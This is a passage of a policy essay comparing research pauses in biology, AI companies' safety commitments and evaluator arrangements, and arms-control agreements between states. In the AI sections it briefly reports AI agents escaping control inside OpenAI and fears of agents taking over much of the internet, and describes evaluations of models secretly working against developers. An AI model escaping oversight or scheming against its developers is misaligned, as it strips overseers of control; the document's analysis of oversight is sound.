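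The American government imposed the next halt itself. In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. That October the White House suspended new funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The suspension covered work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH exempted some projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the suspension with case-by-case review, and it later approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

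### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier. In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts, called for a moratorium, as Genethique reported. According to UN News (2015), the committee accepted changes to the human genome only for medical reasons, and only if descendants would not inherit them.

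The organisers of an international summit in Washington that December were less strict. They called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They did not propose a ban or decide who would judge whether these conditions were met.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. To support his work, he had cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and sought personal fame. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not publicly warned of them. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced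 He Jiankui to three years in prison.

Almost all scientists condemned the experiment, but they disagreed about what to do next. The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong days after the news broke, still wanted to work towards responsible trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, instead called on governments to declare a fixed-term moratorium. Governments have done more than the summits to limit the practice. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and the US Congress has barred regulators since 2015 from considering applications for such trials.

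In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. That same year investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American start-up studying whether such editing can be made safe, and a second company, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. Preventive promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the technique was safe. A company with private money does not depend on the public funders who could discipline most biologists, and it can look for a country with looser laws.

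### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse the handedness of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and several scientists who once hoped to do so now want to prevent it.

In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended the idea of making mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which awarded $4 million to one group of researchers. John Glass, who attended the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was there. Kevin Esvelt of MIT later began to ask whether immune systems, which recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, would fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that attack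 ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. In 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who consulted other experts in the hope that one would find a mistake, but none did.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant. Two of the group wrote in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The signatories agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

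*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, though Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. As of February 2026, there was no formal moratorium.

Supporters of the warning often say that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that they knew of no researchers doing so. Other statements are less clear. In April 2025, members of the group that issued the warning wrote in their slides, *Mirror life* (2025), that "few researchers are actively working toward mirror bacteria". The WHO (2026) wrote in February that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria".

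These statements may be compatible, because a scientist can develop a necessary part without wanting to build the whole organism. According to Smithsonian magazine, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, in order to produce medicines. Adamala told Ornes that the path from such a ribosome to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward, but Zhu thinks a large scientific gap would remain. Adamala's work on ordinary cells may help to close part of that gap. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in July that her team had made simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce. It is plausible that nobody intends to build a mirror organism, but that does not mean progress towards one has stopped.

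Some scientists also think the danger is exaggerated. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and survive poorly. Others point out that immune systems already recognise sugars of both forms. The question is hard to settle without making the organism, though researchers could safely test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

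The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the same disagreement at a workshop held in September 2025. It summarises individual participants' views and is not a consensus report. One participant thought it too early to identify measures for reducing the risk, while others wanted clear technical milestones at which work would stop. Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome might be one of these. This disagreement is more useful than the one about extinction, because scientists can agree on where to stop even if they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

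So far, scientists have given up little by keeping the agreement. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the main benefit of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make without them. According to an estimate in the April 2025 slides, creating the bacteria would take more than ten years even with $500 million to $1 billion. But someone who broke the agreement later might need much less. BBC Science Focus reported that in March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could reduce the cost and let more people try to create the bacteria.

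### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order can act as a checkpoint between a published genetic sequence and someone who wants to use it. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check who their customers were and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

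A determined buyer can therefore try other suppliers, and a member that screens pays for work that a careless competitor skips. In 2023 Esvelt's group tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. So companies can screen as promised and still miss a dangerous order, as Wittmann and colleagues also found with AI-designed proteins.

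Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, but his officials missed the 90-day deadline. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would create a similar one. Some large suppliers support legislation, which would impose the same cost on their competitors. A law could cover private buyers and suppliers as well as the universities and government laboratories that a funding condition reaches.

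### From promises to conditions on money

U.S. rules for dangerous research have followed much the same course. The NIH turned Asilomar's recommendations into funding rules within about 16 months. After the bird-flu dispute, the government issued policies in 2012 and 2014 on research that could easily be misused, and in 2017 it set up a review process for work that might create pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy was meant to combine them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime.

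The replacement, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released on 28 July 2026. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research anywhere in the world. The ban covers experiments that could cause serious harm to society and that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and thinks it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as recreating the 1918 virus. A footnote in the policy adds the creation of mirror organisms, but the policy does not mention mirror ribosomes.

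Research that could have one of these outcomes may still receive funding. The scientist and a panel at her institution must first weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it from becoming the banned kind. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no such concern. If a project unexpectedly becomes the banned kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. She and her institution can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules, and a false certification could also lead to a fraud claim (Mondaq, 2026).

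The new U.S. rules prohibit projects that carry a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and send those with only the potential for one to review. Earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens, which are easy to apply but miss new dangers. The new definition can cover unfamiliar organisms but leaves more to judgement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording could cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories would hinder research on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

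The policy exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. Review begins when someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. The exemption spares much harmless modelling from review, but a dangerous design could be published before any reviewer saw it. The policy leaves journals free to decide what to print and only suggests that they consider stricter review, although a funding agency can require precautions in how scientists share their results.

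The US government will not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by listed institutions and people outside the United States. Before funding risky work in another country with inadequate oversight, officials must assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work. These limits keep American money out of poorly supervised laboratories. They may also reduce the contact through which foreign scientists adopt American safety standards, and they do not stop another government from funding the same experiments.

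Private research is the largest gap. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it every year, but the funding ban does not itself make that work illegal. The policy only encourages companies without federal money to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could count against a company that later applied for a grant or contract. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

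### Why some pauses lasted

The successful pauses covered specific research. Berg's letter named two kinds of experiment, and the influenza researchers stopped a recognisable line of work on one virus. The 2015 summit left each scientist to decide when safety and public agreement were sufficient, which allowed He Jiankui to claim he was acting responsibly.

They also involved a small field whose members knew one another and mostly depended on a few public funders. Anyone who broke the pause would probably have been found out and could have lost grants and reputation. He Jiankui avoided much of this pressure by raising his own money and hiding the work from those who might have stopped him. The new American policy strengthens funders' pressure, but it replaces the narrow requests of 1974 and 2012 with categories that scientists may interpret differently.

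The third condition is the hardest to reproduce. Scientists gave up very little in 1974 and 2012, because they expected to resume soon and their main competitors had stopped too. The rewards for going ahead anyway were much greater in the race for insulin and in the attempt to produce the first edited babies. So few cases cannot prove that the size of the reward explains the difference, and a secret violation of the 1974 or 2012 pause might never have been discovered. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about mirror bacteria. A working mirror ribosome would make the next step easier, and a scientist who took it could expect to become famous.

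## Have AI companies kept joint commitments?

Biologists kept their pauses mainly when they lost little by waiting. AI companies would lose much more, so each has a strong reason to hold back only if its rivals do too. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a joint promise could stop a less careful rival from overtaking a careful leader.

In the same model's earlier example, the challenger would get almost 0.8 by breaking its promise and 0.5 by keeping it. If every breach came to light, a penalty of just over 0.3 would remove the incentive to break it. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Such a promise therefore needs terms clear enough for people to recognise a breach, a way for outsiders to check for one, and a penalty for breaking it. Every serious competitor also has to join, because one that stays out can overtake the others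 without breaking any promise.

### Promises before 2024

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No rival made the same promise in return. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, but this is hard to call a breach because OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safe enough and close enough.

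In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Sam Altman said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, though he did not present this as a pause. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

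The laboratories had promised nothing, so the episode shows only that public pressure was too weak to stop them. Amodei (2026) defends their decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the models of 2023 were too limited to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong, so nobody could have used the extra time well.

Seven AI companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. The text, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes promises to test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish the models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

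*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored what each of the 16 companies had made public against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might protect its weights well without describing how. Some of the later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had less to protect than a frontier developer. But the public could not tell whether a company that scored zero had kept its promise, and no outside body was responsible for checking.

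### Seoul's deadline

The commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each policy was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

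In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had met the deadline with only a draft, which it finished six months later. The signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI.

Most of the leading American developers therefore published the policies they had promised. It was harder to establish whether they followed them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published the report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Each company also set its own thresholds and could change them, as OpenAI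 and Anthropic later did when they made some of their precautions depend on their competitors' actions.

The companies have cooperated more easily on sharing warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A company loses little by telling a rival about a threat they both face. The Forum does not limit how fast its members develop AI, so its success is weak evidence that they would keep a promise to slow down.

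### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the competing companies publicly acknowledged that none of the companies could easily slow down alone. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made on 28 July, the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The programmer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

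The signatories include Amodei and senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how far they disagree. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

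The open letter's signatories agree that somebody should be able to slow AI development, but not on when to do so or who should decide. Signing did not commit anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the company's position that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

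In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asked the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, companies would still train new models but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce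 the danger if researchers used it well.

The first step is for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. The order makes sense because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down until independent evaluators can see what the rival is doing.

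Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among them. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk's support was more qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would give outsiders more time to prepare for a release, but it would not prevent a system from escaping control inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's agents had. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese officials and state media attacked the plan.

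In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A leading company can benefit from an agreement that preserves its lead, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

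In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei took up the question of who should enforce the limits. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also describes how companies can spread good practice without an agreement. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

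In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this tactic but suspects that some applicants cite a safety practice mainly to impress Anthropic. His larger objection is that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example in this way, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Recruits may persuade a company to publish a risk report but are unlikely to persuade it to give up a year's lead.

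### Evaluators inside the companies

By early December, the promise to embed evaluators had produced more results than any other part of the plan. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require deletions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks those deletions were justified.

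Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a credible evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks that freedom, although Anthropic said it would consider relaxing the terms after the review.

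Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He said that banks get large teams that rotate their staff, whereas six people will struggle to read everything a frontier laboratory produces while also designing their own tests. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can punish the bank, but Anthropic chose METR, whose main sanction is publicity.

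OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

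OpenAI's arrangement with evaluators falls short of what Altman promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each organisation receives the access it needs for a defined task, rather than access like an employee's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Evaluators may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no established standards for such work.

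OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. Thezvi suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise, but he thinks it chose good evaluators and hopes the programme will grow into what Altman described.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

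On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates for putting the Accord into effect, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table compares the Accord's terms with those dates.

| What each company agreed to do | Date announced on 3 December | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
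| Empower an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due, though many developers already had safety teams |
| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with evaluators |
| Have an independent committee of its board oversee the work | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
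| Meet the other companies regularly to set standards | None | The companies met officials to discuss the Accord |

None of these terms limits how fast a company develops AI. The Accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a strict evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have complied.

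The Accord is still more useful than a general promise to be responsible. It requires outsiders to check the controls, and its new dates will make some failures obvious. A company that falsely claimed to have met its terms might also face action for deceiving its customers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it with the commitments of 2023 and notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles. The Accord itself leaves legislation for later, saying that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

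### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

The second step in Amodei's plan may be illegal in the United States, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or compete less hard. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to each doing so on its own. They cite the July employee statement as an early sign of an agreement. Two weeks before the lawsuit, the lawmakers had asked the companies for a joint framework, which would be much the same thing that the plaintiffs call unlawful.

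The companies can reply that several executives publicly agreeing with an essay is not a contract. A court would normally want evidence that they had committed themselves to one another. But the plan needs a working agreement with set limits, which would make that defence much weaker.

AI companies could not rely on good motives as a legal defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down can hurt the public when it delays a safety improvement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to obstruct work on them.

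Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen orders but still compete on price, speed and the amount of DNA they sell. AI companies could agree on which tests a model must pass. Such a standard might slow careless developers without setting a pace for everyone, although a six-month test would limit pace in practice.

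Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Biotechnology offers a partial precedent. In July 2020 the Justice Department sent six drug companies a letter saying it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information on manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. The letter stated only the department's intentions, so customers could still sue. The drug companies also wanted to increase production, whereas AI companies would be seeking to slow down. AI companies would therefore be safer with an exemption from Congress or a law that imposed the limit directly.

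The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that companies can begin to provide confidence in their safety without an exemption or legislation. This is true of evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own. It does not solve the problem for limits on pace, and the companies had announced no such limits by early December.

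### The companies outside

A lawful agreement among American companies would still leave out most Chinese developers. If developers outside the agreement kept their old speed while the signatories slowed down, they would eventually catch up. By then, the agreement would have delayed the frontier by the number of months the outsiders started behind, however sharply the signatories slowed. For example, if the outsiders started four months behind and the signatories went at half speed, the outsiders would catch up after eight months, and the signatories would have gained four months for safety work.

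Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about four to eight months. If those estimates are right, the leaders could not gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants if only they slowed down. They could gain a year if Trump is right that the United States is a year ahead of China. The signatories might also gain more time than these figures suggest, because some followers learn from the leaders' methods and their models' answers, and would slow down with them.

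Supporters of an agreement can add that the leading companies reach each new danger first. If the first model able to break into most computer systems arrives four months later, programmers have four more months to repair those systems. This is a good reason for the leading companies to slow down somewhat, but it does not stop competitors from overtaking them.

Chinese companies are willing to make some commitments. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and in December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance announced safety commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. But they have less reason to join a plan designed partly to preserve an American lead. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A shared testing standard might attract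 more Chinese companies than a limit on pace, since they could meet it without agreeing to stay behind.

Meta and Nvidia have signed the Accord, which calls for them to monitor their models during deployment, but they can't do this for the models they release with open weights. A useful commitment for open models would have to give evaluators time to finish their work before the release, as Z.AI did with its security partners.

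### Evidence that would persuade a sceptic

Meeting the December and January dates would be a start, but hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a profitable model. Many of the companies already had safety teams before the Accord, so having one would not show that the agreement had changed anything.

Better evidence would be a report in which an evaluator contradicted the company that had given it access, followed by a documented change in what the company did. The evaluator would need to say what it had asked to see, what the company had refused, and whether any deletions had affected its conclusions. METR has proposed rules of this kind, including private interviews with staff. Reports on all six companies, using the same tests, would also show whether any of them had chosen a more lenient evaluator.

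To show that they can keep a joint promise about pace, the companies would have to state a limit in advance, such as a minimum period of testing between finishing a model and using it widely. It would be meaningful evidence if a company then held back a model that was ready to sell, an outsider confirmed the reason, and its closest rivals kept to the same limit instead of using the delay to overtake it. This would be especially persuasive if no recent accident explained the caution. If a company broke the limit without consequence, the others would have little reason to keep to it.

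## Have states kept agreements on dangerous technology?

A state that breaks an agreement risks retaliation only from the other parties, and only if they find out, whereas a company that breaks a joint promise may face a court or a regulator. States have made few agreements to limit weapons, and even fewer with inspections.

### Why arms control is rare

Fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival's inspectors look wherever they liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse such inspections because they would reveal more than whether the state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather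 use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

In their model, one state has promised not to arm, and another watches it. If the first state works on a weapon in secret for one round, it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side notices the attempt with probability τ. If it succeeds, it reveals the weapon itself, because a secret weapon wins no concessions. The attempt costs k. Having the weapon is worth G more to the state than being caught and punished. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for future rounds, the first state keeps its promise if

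(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a round of secret work has a 10% chance of success, the watching state must be able to detect at least 22% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must be able to detect at least 63%. Suppose also that any inspections thorough enough to detect more than half of failed attempts would let the inspectors learn how to win a war. The two states could then agree to ban the slower weapon but not the faster one. If inspections had no such side effect, some level of inspection would always suit both states better than an arms race, however tempting the weapon.

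Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

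Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, because spies and newspapers could count ships without anyone's permission. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, since those limits would have required inspections. British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how little war material the country had in store, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

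Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure does not isolate spending caused by fear of inspections, since a state may also arm to become stronger than its rival. Their model also assumes that a state responds when it catches another state cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, doubts this. According to NIPP (2026), the United States often avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better inspections would achieve less than the model suggests.

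### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Political scientists later compared 24 kinds of weapons technology on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. When its use is widespread, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used.

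| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armed forces and industry use it? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Usually | For a few tasks | Limits that satellites could check, and later inspections |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Very widely | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | Not easily | For a few tasks | Inspections of civilian plants |
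| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Not easily | Very widely in industry | A ban without inspections |
| AI | Seldom | More widely each year | No limits on capability |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so countries that promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons had to let inspectors into their civilian plants. They could tolerate this because inspecting a civilian plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

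Compliance is harder to check in biology, because vaccine research can look like weapons work and the evidence may be microscopic. It may be harder still in AI, because the same model can help a shop manage its stock or help an army choose targets, and the difference may lie in code that neither companies nor armies want to show. The political scientists concluded that states could not overcome the obstacles to limiting military AI.

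States may be able to control a dangerous technology even when it is widespread and has civilian uses. Chemical plants are everywhere and can make weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, so armies had little else to hide at the inspected sites, and chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. This is encouraging for biology, since few armies depend on biological weapons, but less so for AI, which armed forces want to use in almost everything they do.

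States can also limit both the military and civilian uses of a technology so that they don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish army lorries from farm lorries, but everyone would have lost the use of them. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the computing power used to train any model, military or civilian. Whether outsiders could check the chips is a technical question, but the political difficulty is clear, because a government would have to give up commercial products as well as weapons.

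### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required him to. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that a ban might stop poorer countries from acquiring them. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature, and it took effect in 1975.

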